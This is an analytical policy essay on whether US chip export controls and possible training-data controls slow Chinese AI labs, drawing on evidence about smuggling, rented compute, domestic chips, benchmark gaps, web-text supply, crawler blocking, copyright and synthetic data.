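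The companies' actions are better evidence. They rent chips overseas, and FDD says smuggled chips often sell at large markups. FDD and Feith both treat this black market as proof that the controls are working. The markups are good evidence that the companies need the chips, but poor evidence that the controls keep chips from them, because that depends on how many get through. By the same reasoning, the $500 million that Chinese labs reportedly spend with American data companies would be a sign that they need American data.

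Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 is evidence against compute being the chokepoint, since a government desperate for compute would probably have taken the million chips. Feith suggests that officials may want to force labs to use Huawei's chips or may be holding out for Blackwells, or that the labs may already have better chips by other routes. Tang and Tran think Beijing would treat H200 imports as a stopgap while domestic factories expand. If they are right, the Chinese government feels the shortage but considers long-term dependence on Nvidia the greater danger.

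Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, nearly four years after the first controls. FDD had already argued that the controls exist to slow and degrade China's progress and were never going to stop it. The American Action Forum agrees that they can only slow China, citing the Cold War, when Western controls delayed the Soviet bloc's access to technology without preventing it. This is a reasonable standard, but it is hard to show that the controls have failed to meet it, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if their makers had been free to buy Blackwells. A Chinese model that trails by a few months is consistent with controls that delayed China by a year and with controls that barely delayed it.

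### Compute when algorithms drive the gains

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, complicates this case in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years, and reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

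That is not a prohibitive amount. If an H100 manages about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, some 40% of its rated speed, then 32,000 of them could do the work in 90 days. Chinese companies have millions of AI chips. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about a tenth as many operations to pretrain, but a large Chinese lab could close that gap by giving a single training run more of its chips.

*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones could soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, so the largest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Even with that caveat, it is harder to argue that chip controls work by keeping rivals from running a single frontier-sized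 training job.

Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because the final training run is only one use of a lab's chips. Researchers find better algorithms by trying many ideas, and each trial takes compute. Labs also use chips to generate synthetic data and to serve customers. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, from Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. That rate is around 40 times the $1 billion a year that Hovde estimated each leading lab spends on data. Much of the compute serves customers, and Hovde's figure is from 2025, but no plausible adjustment for these would bring the two figures close together.

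Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how experiments turn into better algorithms:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the compute available for research. With equal labour, a lab with a third of its rival's research compute would progress at about 61% of the rival's speed, and a lab with a tenth would progress at about 35%. The exponents are assumptions, so these numbers are only illustrative. But they give supporters of chip controls a better argument than the size of training runs does: a shortage of chips slows the search for new methods, every month, even when the lab has enough for its next model. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours regulations that limit research compute.

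In the model, each lab has to discover everything itself. A real lab that is short of chips can also read a competitor's papers, hire its staff or study its open models, and none of these takes much compute. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods, which other Chinese labs can then use without repeating the experiments. How far a lab with few chips falls behind therefore depends partly on how fast other labs' discoveries reach it, and chip controls don't slow that.

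## The case that neither lever holds for long

Published research is one way around a shortage of chips, and a third group of analysts expects a determined rival to find others. The rival can get by with less of the restricted input, obtain it illegally or learn to make it. If these analysts are right, controls on chips or on data will delay the rival by some months but won't give Washington a lasting lead.

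### Why a single control might wear out

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) states this view most bluntly. The London think tank expects that "any single point of control will be circumvented", because demand for AI is so strong that smugglers and resellers in third countries will keep taking the risk, and because developers can improve their models with better algorithms instead of more chips. Its main example is DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models it attributes partly to synthetic data. Chatham House also thinks that chip controls do little to prevent good models from being widely used, which it believes matters as well as building the best model first.

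Even so, Chatham House accepts that controls leave Chinese companies with less compute, and it recommends more of them. It wants governments to combine limits on training compute, limits on how people can use powerful models, and identity checks on cloud customers, because a rival would find it much harder to get past all three at once. Supporters of data controls could similarly argue that if DeepSeek made up for missing chips partly with data, restricting both would leave it fewer substitutes. But Chatham House doesn't include training data among its measures, and limits on data might be weak because it is so easy to copy.

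*Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, examined weak points in the assumptions behind US policy, including the assumption that controls would throttle China's own chip production. China could not buy EUV machines, but its leading chipmaker, SMIC, could still make fairly advanced chips on older machines by printing the finest layers in several passes. This method wastes many chips, but the *Financial Times* had reported that the usable share of Huawei's AI chips from SMIC's line rose from 20% to 40% in a year. Dutch and Japanese companies were still servicing the machines they had sold to Chinese factories. News of a planned American ban on high-bandwidth memory also reached the press six months early, which gave Huawei time to stockpile it.

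Another assumption was that American companies could keep the benefits of their investments from rivals. OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers, in September 2024. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which performed comparably, and charged about 4% of OpenAI's price for access.

Goujon and colleagues see efficiency as a complement to compute, so they disagree with the many people who took R1 as proof that scarcity makes labs inventive and that chip controls therefore defeat themselves. Suppose an American lab has ten times as many chips as a Chinese lab, and the Chinese lab finds a way to get twice as much out of each. The American lab's effective lead falls to five to one, but it returns to ten to one if the Chinese lab publishes the method and the American lab adopts it. Scarcity may well have made DeepSeek more inventive, but because DeepSeek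 publishes its methods, its competitors benefit too.

### Chips that reach Chinese labs anyway

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time Huang had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced chips into China.

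Huang (2026) added in the written version, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that no company could stop smuggling alone and that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed would divert them to China. The admission about smuggling is embarrassing for Nvidia, which makes it good evidence that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show how much.

Smuggling chips may matter less for the best Chinese models than renting them abroad. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Practitioners had described the same arrangement in July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues 2026, Asia Society) concludes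 from those conversations that Chinese labs still train frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips, which they reach through partners abroad.

Kimi K3 seems to have been developed with rented chips. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news summary, cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in K3's development. If so, the export controls had a large gap, and K3 doesn't show that a Chinese lab can reach the frontier without American chips.

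Renting chips abroad was mostly legal until BIS's rule of November 2026, so a government could restrict it by changing the rules, whereas smuggling was already illegal. Early reports suggest the new rule is having an effect. Cornelißen writes that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but was now aiming for the end of the year, possibly slipping into 2027. If Moonshot lost all its foreign compute, the time between its flagship models could grow from six months to twelve or more, and Kimi K4 would not appear until mid-2027. These forecasts come from unnamed insiders, and release dates in the industry often slip by a few weeks anyway.

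### What Chinese chips can do

If rented chips become harder to get, labs will need to train on Chinese ones. The best evidence that they can is LongCat-2.0, a model released in 2026 by Meituan, a company known for food delivery. According to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*, Meituan trained it on more than 50,000 Chinese chips and over 35 trillion tokens, slightly more text than DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The model scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

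There is some doubt about how many chips Meituan used and which kind. The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes Meituan as describing a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. But xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, finds no total in the company's official material, which doesn't name the chip either. Outsiders have inferred from technical details that it was Huawei's Ascend 910C. Whether other labs follow depends less on the exact count than on how much engineering time and how many failed runs the project took.

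*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), written for Epoch AI, covers job advertisements from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that the six labs often use Chinese chips for inference, which means running a finished model for users, but rarely for pretraining large models. The labs do use them for post-training and for small models, such as a 16-billion-parameter image generator from Z.ai. One ByteDance advertisement sought an expert in Nvidia's software to speed up inference, while another gave priority to applicants who knew chips from Huawei or its Chinese competitor Cambricon. Job advertisements are indirect evidence, and these did not mention chips rented abroad.

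Software is one reason the switch is slow. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes post-training DeepSeek's V4 models on a Huawei system, a project that included building an AI agent specifically to speed up the low-level routines that run on Huawei's chips. Graylin heard at the Shanghai conference that those chips were about two generations behind the best. Huawei tries to compensate by linking up to 8,192 of its newer chips to work as one large computer, and the full system is due in the last quarter of 2026.

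Triolo, who wrote another part of the Asia Society report, expects Moonshot and Alibaba to move inference, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to Huawei first and to keep flagship pretraining on Nvidia as long as they can get the chips. The new rule may shorten that period, which could slow Moonshot in 2027 while giving Huawei the demanding customer it needs to improve its software.

### How far Chinese models trail

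No single number captures the gap. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a Capabilities Index and converts score differences into months. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, combines ten evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives Moonshot's October model 55 points, which Schock (2026), in *Aufholjagd 🐉 Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle*, compares with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) has a later comparison, from December.

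Governments also run tests. The Decoder covers an assessment of DeepSeek V4-Pro by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested K3's cyberattack ability, and Shen (2026) reports the scores in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Measure | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | Best Chinese and best US models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
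| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Artificial Analysis, October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 | 55 against 58 points |
| EconoTimes, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leading closed models | 11 to 12 points |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro and US models | About 8 months |
| CAISI and the UK institute, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and leading US models in cyberattacks | 32.2% against 76.2% |

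Most of the strongest open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, are now Chinese, so the four-month figure is a rough guide to the national gap in 2026. EconoTimes gives K3.1 Pro's score as 46 or 47, not 55, so Artificial Analysis had probably changed the index in the meantime. The two figures for K3.1 Pro therefore don't show that it fell far behind within weeks.

The size of the gap in months also depends on how it is measured. Suppose a Chinese model comes out in July and its score falls between those of American models from January and April. The gap is six months against the weaker January model and three against the stronger April model. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit a trend line to each country's models and measure the distance between the lines, but admits this could understate a sudden jump like K3.

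K3 did look like a jump. It had 2.8 trillion parameters and topped a coding ranking run by Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Within days analysts were suggesting that the gap could shrink to "weeks", as Shen (2026) reported in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. K3 had nearly caught up in some kinds of work, but the cyberattack results, which came out the same week, showed it was far behind in one that worries governments most.

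K3's successor may matter more for the argument about data. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with further post-training. Three months after K3, it scored 11 points higher on the Intelligence Index and passed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot apparently gained those points through post-training, without pretraining a larger model. Labs buy specialist data for post-training and can already run it on Chinese chips.

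### One gap, two readings

Critics of the controls think these figures show failure, because after four years of restrictions Chinese labs are still only months behind, and the most recent average lags are shorter than the long-run average. Supporters point out that, by Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and no Chinese model has come within four months. CAISI thinks the gap is widening, but The Decoder notes that an independent index shows it roughly constant and suspects CAISI of having a political agenda.

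Both readings assume that the gap mainly reflects chips, but it may not. Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford, yet EconoTimes reports that Amazon's Ergo model took 177 days to match Claude Fable 5 on a separate index. If that is right, a lag of about six months is normal even for a rich American company that isn't in the lead. Chinese labs also distil American models, which could make the gap narrower than chips alone would allow.

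In early 2025, according to Goujon and colleagues, BIS officials expected the gap to widen as American labs moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Chinese labs stayed on older ones. The gap has not clearly widened, but the prediction remains untested because Chinese labs rented Blackwells abroad. The November rule could create the conditions to test it, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, which would be only two months more than the average since 2023.

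Supporters of controls reply that even leaky controls are worthwhile if they make AI development harder for the rival. According to Graylin, they see the two-generation lag in chips and the hours spent adapting models to Huawei's hardware as the policy's intended effects. They cite projections from Congress that China won't match the H200 with its own chips until 2028. The cyberattack scores suggest why a lead of a few months could be valuable. If American models find a software flaw first, the software's owners have time to fix it before anyone can download a Chinese model able to exploit it.

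Critics answer that Washington can reverse a control but China will keep whatever it learned while working around it. Graylin judges that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". This seems a fair description of chip controls, whose narrow success rests on machines that Chinese contacts thought China was still about five years from replacing with a usable domestic version. Supporters of data controls would need to show a comparable delay, and nobody has yet suggested that building a simulated consulting firm, for example, would take five years.

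### Telling delay from failure

A controlled experiment is impossible, but some evidence would help, starting with a count of leaked chips. Congress has been considering the Chip Security Act, which would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places. If most of China's advanced compute turned out to be smuggled, a narrow gap would be weak evidence of how well its labs cope without American chips. If few chips were leaking and the gap stayed narrow, substitution would be the better explanation. It would also help to know how quickly China can make its own chips. If it made chips like the H200 in quantity well before 2028, that would suggest that the controls had delayed it less than their supporters claim, and had perhaps sped up its effort to replace Nvidia.

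Release dates in 2027 should also be informative, but a late Kimi K4 could have either of two causes. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* describes how Washington restricted foreign compute just as American labs clamped down on distillation. Comparing companies would help separate the two. Moonshot reportedly depends on rented Nvidia chips, while Meituan has a large domestic cluster. If Moonshot slows down and Meituan doesn't, the loss of chips is the likelier cause. If both slow down, the loss of American outputs becomes more plausible, provided Meituan was using them to a similar extent, which outsiders don't know. If Moonshot releases K4 in early 2027, close to its old schedule, and it matches the best American models, it will be hard to argue that the new rule delayed Moonshot at all.

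## Is public text scarce for a rival lab?

A Chinese lab needs public text because it cannot pretrain a frontier model without trillions of tokens of text. Whether Washington could exploit that need depends on how much good text exists and whether anyone can keep it from Chinese labs specifically.

### From raw crawl to training text

Most web text in training sets comes from archives like Common Crawl, a non-profit collection of hundreds of billions of pages that anyone can download. Commercial crawling companies sell similar collections, and the largest labs also run their own crawlers. Code comes mainly from public repositories. Many books and scientific papers exist only as PDFs or scans, so labs run them through text-recognition models, which takes some compute.

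Labs discard most of the raw text they collect. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for the first open model from Reflection, an American company. Reflection started with 245 billion pages from Common Crawl and commercial suppliers, and deleting exact copies left 97 billion documents. It then sorted these by subject, set the non-English ones aside for separate treatment, and cut the rest in stages.

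| Stage | General English pages (trillion tokens) | Maths, code and science pages (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| After sorting | 100.8 | 10.2 |
| After removing near-duplicates | 47.0 | 5.7 |
| After rule-based filters, such as document length | 14.9 | 4.6 |
| After quality classifiers | 6.7 | 3.1 |

Reflection kept less than 9% of the sorted text. It separated the technical pages early because the usual filters would have removed 80–88% of the technical tokens it ended up using. For the last step, it trained small classifiers on documents a language model had graded. It then compared its classifier for English pages with a widely used open one by training small models on the text each ranked highest. The models trained on the open classifier's selection would have needed about 35% more compute to predict general web text as well as those trained on Reflection's.

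Skill at filtering therefore saves compute, and Reflection has described its method in enough detail for others to imitate much of it.

A lab can also skip most of this work by using open datasets, which Chinese labs can download too. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with a strong emphasis on Korean. Its developers pretrained it on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from datasets Nvidia has released. The chipmaker AMD took all 7.1 trillion pretraining tokens for its own model from publicly documented open datasets, according to *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026).

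### How much text exists

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) predicted that language models would use up the world's high-quality text by 2024. A 2024 revision moved the date to 2028. By then, other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than hand-picked books and papers, which raised the estimate of good text about fivefold. Research had also shown that models can benefit from training on the same text several times.

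The revised estimate starts from Google's search index, which Villalobos and colleagues put at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds around 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These figures give roughly 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allows for the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues assume that 10–40% of this text is good enough to train on, and that training on it repeatedly can be equivalent to having up to five times as much text. They call the result the effective stock and estimate it at about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be as low as 100 trillion or as high as 1,000 trillion.

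They estimated demand by combining a projection based on compute with the past growth of training sets, which they found to be about 2.4-fold a year. They expect a single model to use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The expected date is 2027 if labs overtrain moderately, which means training a smaller model on more text so that it is cheaper to run.

This forecast now looks too early. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If the largest training sets had grown 2.4-fold a year from there, they would have reached about 36 trillion tokens in 2025 and 86 trillion in 2026. Alibaba did report 36 trillion in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), but in 2026 DeepSeek reported 33 trillion and Meituan a little over 35 trillion.

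The leading American labs may have gone further, but Kaplan's ceiling of 10^26 operations for most of the 2026 Claude models gives some guide. Villalobos and colleagues use a standard rule for the number of tokens D that makes the best use of a compute budget C:

D = √(20 × C / 6)

A training run of 10^26 operations calls for about 18 trillion tokens, or 41 trillion with moderate overtraining. The forecast for 2028 assumed a run of about 5 × 10^28 operations, 500 times as many. Labs have instead put much of their extra compute into post-training and research, which use little public text.

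### How much of it Chinese labs use

DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot made Kimi K2.5 by training the original K2 on another 15 trillion tokens, some of them not from text.

| Model | Tokens read in pretraining | Share of a 300-trillion stock |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion | 5% |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | 5% |
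| Kimi K2.5 | About 30.5 trillion, including K2's | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 33 trillion | 11% |
| LongCat-2.0 | Over 35 trillion | 12% |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | 12% |
| Beam (US) | 23.8 trillion | 8% |
| Nemotron 3 Super (US) | 25 trillion | 8% |

A training run of 15 trillion tokens uses 5% of the effective stock of 300 trillion. The share would be 15% at the bottom of the stock's estimated range and 1.5% at the top.

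Chinese labs would run out of chips long before they ran out of text. By the rule above, making good use of all 300 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10^28 operations, roughly 2,800 times as many as DeepSeek used to pretrain V4-Pro. Doing this in 90 days would take nearly 9 million H100s running at 40% of their rated speed. That is almost twice the number of AI chips of all kinds that CSIS counted in China.

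A shortage of public text would therefore first affect the labs with the most compute, which are American. They could keep improving their models for a while by training larger ones on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could produce gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before progress levels off.

Some kinds of text are scarcer than the average suggests, though. Reflection had only 13.7 trillion unique tokens for Beam and repeated some of them to reach 23.8 trillion. It trained the model on the code 2.3 times on average and on the scientific and mathematical text 2.1 times. Alibaba used text recognition on scanned and PDF-like documents, which it says added trillions of tokens to Qwen3's corpus. Good technical text is scarce for both American and Chinese labs, so the shortage gives Washington nothing to withhold.

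### How often a model can reread the same text

The simplest way for a lab to cope with a shortage of text is to train on the same text several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models to measure how useful repeated text is. With compute held fixed, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times over ended with a loss (a measure of prediction error) only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once.

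They summarised the results in a formula for the amount of fresh text that would have taught the model as much:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first reading, and R* is a constant that Muennighoff and colleagues estimated at about 15. With three repeats, D′ is about 3.7 × U, so four readings are worth nearly as much as four times the text. With 15 repeats it is about 10.5 × U, and further repeats add little. D′ can never exceed 16 × U, however often the model rereads the text. The team also found that mixing in Python code improved a model's language skills as much as doubling the number of tokens.

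Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, are less optimistic about heavy repetition. A token on its second reading was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one in their experiments, but the value fell with each further reading. They define a critical number of readings, R_c, at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one, and fit it as

R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

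where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. Moonshot's K2 activates 32 billion of its 1 trillion parameters for each token. Counting only the active ones, R_c comes to about 12 readings, and counting all of them it comes to about 5. This is a rough guide, because the formula comes from far smaller models that use all their parameters at once.

Even five readings would be about three times Beam's average of 1.7. A lab like Moonshot could probably double or triple its training tokens without finding new text if it spread the repeats out. Chai and Xiong found that repeating the same chunk of text several times in a row made models much worse, and that beyond a certain point, extra compute on a fixed corpus makes them worse. Labs can also add machine-written text.

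### Chinese text and closed platforms

About 1% of websites are in Chinese and roughly half are in English, according to the survey company W3Techs. Chinese labs can crawl English pages as easily as anyone else, so this isn't the severe handicap it would be if they had to rely on Chinese pages. Code and mathematics are also much the same in every language. Qwen3's corpus covers 119 languages and dialects, up from 29 for its predecessor. Before fine-tuning, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 90.1 on a standard set of English exam questions and 93.1 on a Chinese one, according to *DeepSeek-V4*. The tests differ in difficulty, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but neither score suggests a shortage of text in its language.

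Much Chinese writing is also in apps such as WeChat, where outside crawlers can't easily reach it. American companies hold similar stores. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens worldwide, far more than the effective public stock. They doubt that labs will use much of it, since the writing is poorer, it is split among rival companies, and training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy. They calculate that even using all of it would delay the exhaustion date by only about a year and a half.

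China and the United States each have text that the other can't download. Tencent has WeChat, and Meta has Facebook and Instagram. But Tencent and Meta are not well ahead of DeepSeek and Anthropic, which own no social network, so casual posts and messages are probably not worth much for training frontier models.

### Websites that block crawlers

Site owners have begun to close the public web to AI companies. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited 14,000 web domains behind three open training sets, including each site's robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in the three sets came from sites whose robots.txt fully barred at least one major AI or archive crawler. By April 2024, 5–7% did. Among the largest and best-maintained sites, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year, and news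 sites added restrictions fastest.

| Crawler | Share of tokens from top sites that fully bar it, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25.9% |
| Anthropic | 13.3% |
| Common Crawl | 13.3% |
| Google's AI crawler | 9.8% |
| Meta | 4.1% |

These figures cover the top sites in C4, one of the training sets. Site owners have to list each crawler by name, so they tend to block the famous ones and forget the rest. Longpre and colleagues conclude that this favours less well-known developers. They didn't track any Chinese company's crawler, but by the same reasoning a young lab like Moonshot would probably meet fewer barriers than OpenAI. ByteDance is too big to benefit. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in July 2024 that ByteDance's crawler was the most active AI crawler on its network and the one customers blocked most often.

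Whether labs obey crawling restrictions matters more than what the restrictions say. A robots.txt file has no legal force and stops only crawlers whose operators choose to obey it. Sites can also ban crawling in their terms of service, as the sites behind about 45% of C4's tokens do, but most crawlers ignore those terms. If American labs follow the rules because they fear lawsuits and bad publicity, and Chinese labs don't, only the American labs have less text to train on.

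Technical barriers are harder to ignore. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers, and said that more than a million existing customers had already chosen to do so. But the block stops only new visits. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and Chinese labs can keep whatever they downloaded before a site blocked their crawlers.

### Does copyright hurt the home side more?

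American labs argue that the law could make this imbalance much worse. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House, which was collecting comments for its AI Action Plan, that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers have unfettered access to data and American companies lose the protection of fair use. Fair use is the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent.

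Some evidence supports the Chinese half of this claim. DeepSeek disclosed in a 2024 paper on its DeepSeek-VL model that it had used 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, a site that distributes pirated books. The site's operators wrote in early 2025 that they had given about 30 companies, most of them Chinese, fast access to the collection.

American labs used pirated books too. Court records show that Meta took books from Library Genesis, a similar site. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies. If an average book has 100,000 words, those copies contain about 0.9 trillion tokens, or 6% of Kimi K2's training run. Books are probably worth more per token than web pages, but labs in both countries have had them.

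The penalty differs. Judge Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. That is a very large copyright settlement, but it equals about two weeks of the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at the rate Epoch AI estimates for the third quarter of 2026.

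Other judges in 2025 were less favourable to the labs. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta two days after Alsup's decision, but mainly because the authors who sued had argued their case badly. He thought training on protected books without permission would often be illegal, because a flood of AI-written books could destroy the market for the originals. In February, a federal court in Delaware had rejected the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal summaries to build a competing research tool. These trial-court decisions don't bind other judges.

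Losing fair use would more likely mean paying for text than losing it, contrary to what OpenAI's warning assumes. At $20 a copy, 7 million books would cost $140 million, which a leading lab could easily afford. But a lab couldn't license the whole web, because it can't negotiate with millions of site owners. OpenAI was also a defendant in several copyright suits when it wrote to the White House, so it had its own reasons to present fair use as a matter of national security.

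The warning is more persuasive when applied to smaller American developers, which could not afford large licences. Some already voluntarily exclude some data. Reflection, for example, removed code files with restrictive licences from Beam's corpus, but a competitor that ignores licences can train on them.

OpenAI's argument implies that Washington has no good way to keep public text from Chinese labs. A strict copyright ruling would bind companies that American courts can reach, including Chinese ones that sell in the United States, but DeepSeek would keep the pages it has already downloaded.

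### What would make public text bind

Public text could still become a constraint on Chinese labs if the owners of the best sites put new material behind technical barriers, licensed it to American labs, and refused both Chinese labs and the resellers who might buy for them. Washington would have to make many publishers, including foreign ones, refuse at once, and they would want compensation for the lost sales.

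Losing volume alone would do a rival lab little harm. Suppose a Chinese lab lost a quarter of its unique text, about four times the share that Longpre and colleagues found to be fully blocked, and trained twice on a third of the remainder to replace it. Using Chai and Xiong's lowest figure for the value of a second reading, its training run would be worth about 3% fewer fresh tokens than before the loss.

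Lost content would be harder to replace. Training again on a 2024 crawl can't teach a model about software, research or events from 2027, and if the missing pages were mostly technical, the damage to coding and science could be much greater than 3%. A model with a search tool can look up some of what it missed. The lab could also buy ordinary subscriptions through a third country and copy the content, and to stop this, a publisher would have to distinguish a training crawler from a paying customer.

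## Can synthetic data make up for missing human data?

A lab that cannot find enough good technical text, or buy the worked examples and tasks it needs, can generate them with a model. How well this synthetic data replaces human work depends on how the lab produces it.

### Four ways to make training data

The simplest method is to have a model rewrite existing text, such as a web page or an encyclopedia article, in another style, for example as questions and answers. For Kimi K2, Moonshot's program split long documents into pieces, had a model rewrite each piece in context, joined the results, and checked them against the originals for changes in meaning. *Kimi K2* reports a test in which Moonshot trained an early version of the model on wiki text and then gave it SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.76% after training on the raw text ten times, 27.39% after training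 on one rewritten version ten times, and 28.94% after training once on each of ten rewritten versions.

A lab can also generate new lessons and problems. A model given the same request repeatedly tends to write similar problems, so the lab has to force variety. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi (no relation to Moonshot's K2), describes one way to do this. For each programming task, the generating model received one of 1,304 algorithms, a random snippet of real code, and random settings for difficulty, style and subject. This produced 259 million tasks.

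The third method is to generate solutions and keep the correct ones. A model attempts each problem several times, a program compares the final answers with a known answer or runs the code against tests, and the lab trains on the attempts that pass. The model only needs to succeed occasionally, but an attempt can pass with faulty reasoning if its final answer is correct.

The last method is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, which needs no solutions from another model.

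| Method | Model needed | Checker needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting text | A modest one, plus text to rewrite | Helpful, to catch changes in meaning |
| Generating lessons and problems | A capable one, because much of the content comes from it | Optional for lessons; gradable problems also need answers or tests |
| Generating solutions and keeping the correct ones | One that sometimes succeeds | Yes |
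| Reinforcement learning on gradable tasks | Only the lab's own | Yes |

### Learning to reason from a checker

DeepSeek tested the last method with R1-Zero, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes. It took the pretrained version of V3, skipped fine-tuning on examples, and went straight to problems in maths, coding, science and logic. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. A program gave credit for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. Leaving the format credit aside, the training signal for each attempt was

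A = (r − m) / s

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the average of the 16 scores and s is their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, and training makes the first kind more likely and the second less. If all 16 succeed or all fail, the scores are identical and the problem teaches the model nothing. Moonshot therefore chose problems of moderate difficulty for K2.

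R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and as it began to revise its own work, it used words such as "wait" and "check" five to seven times as often.

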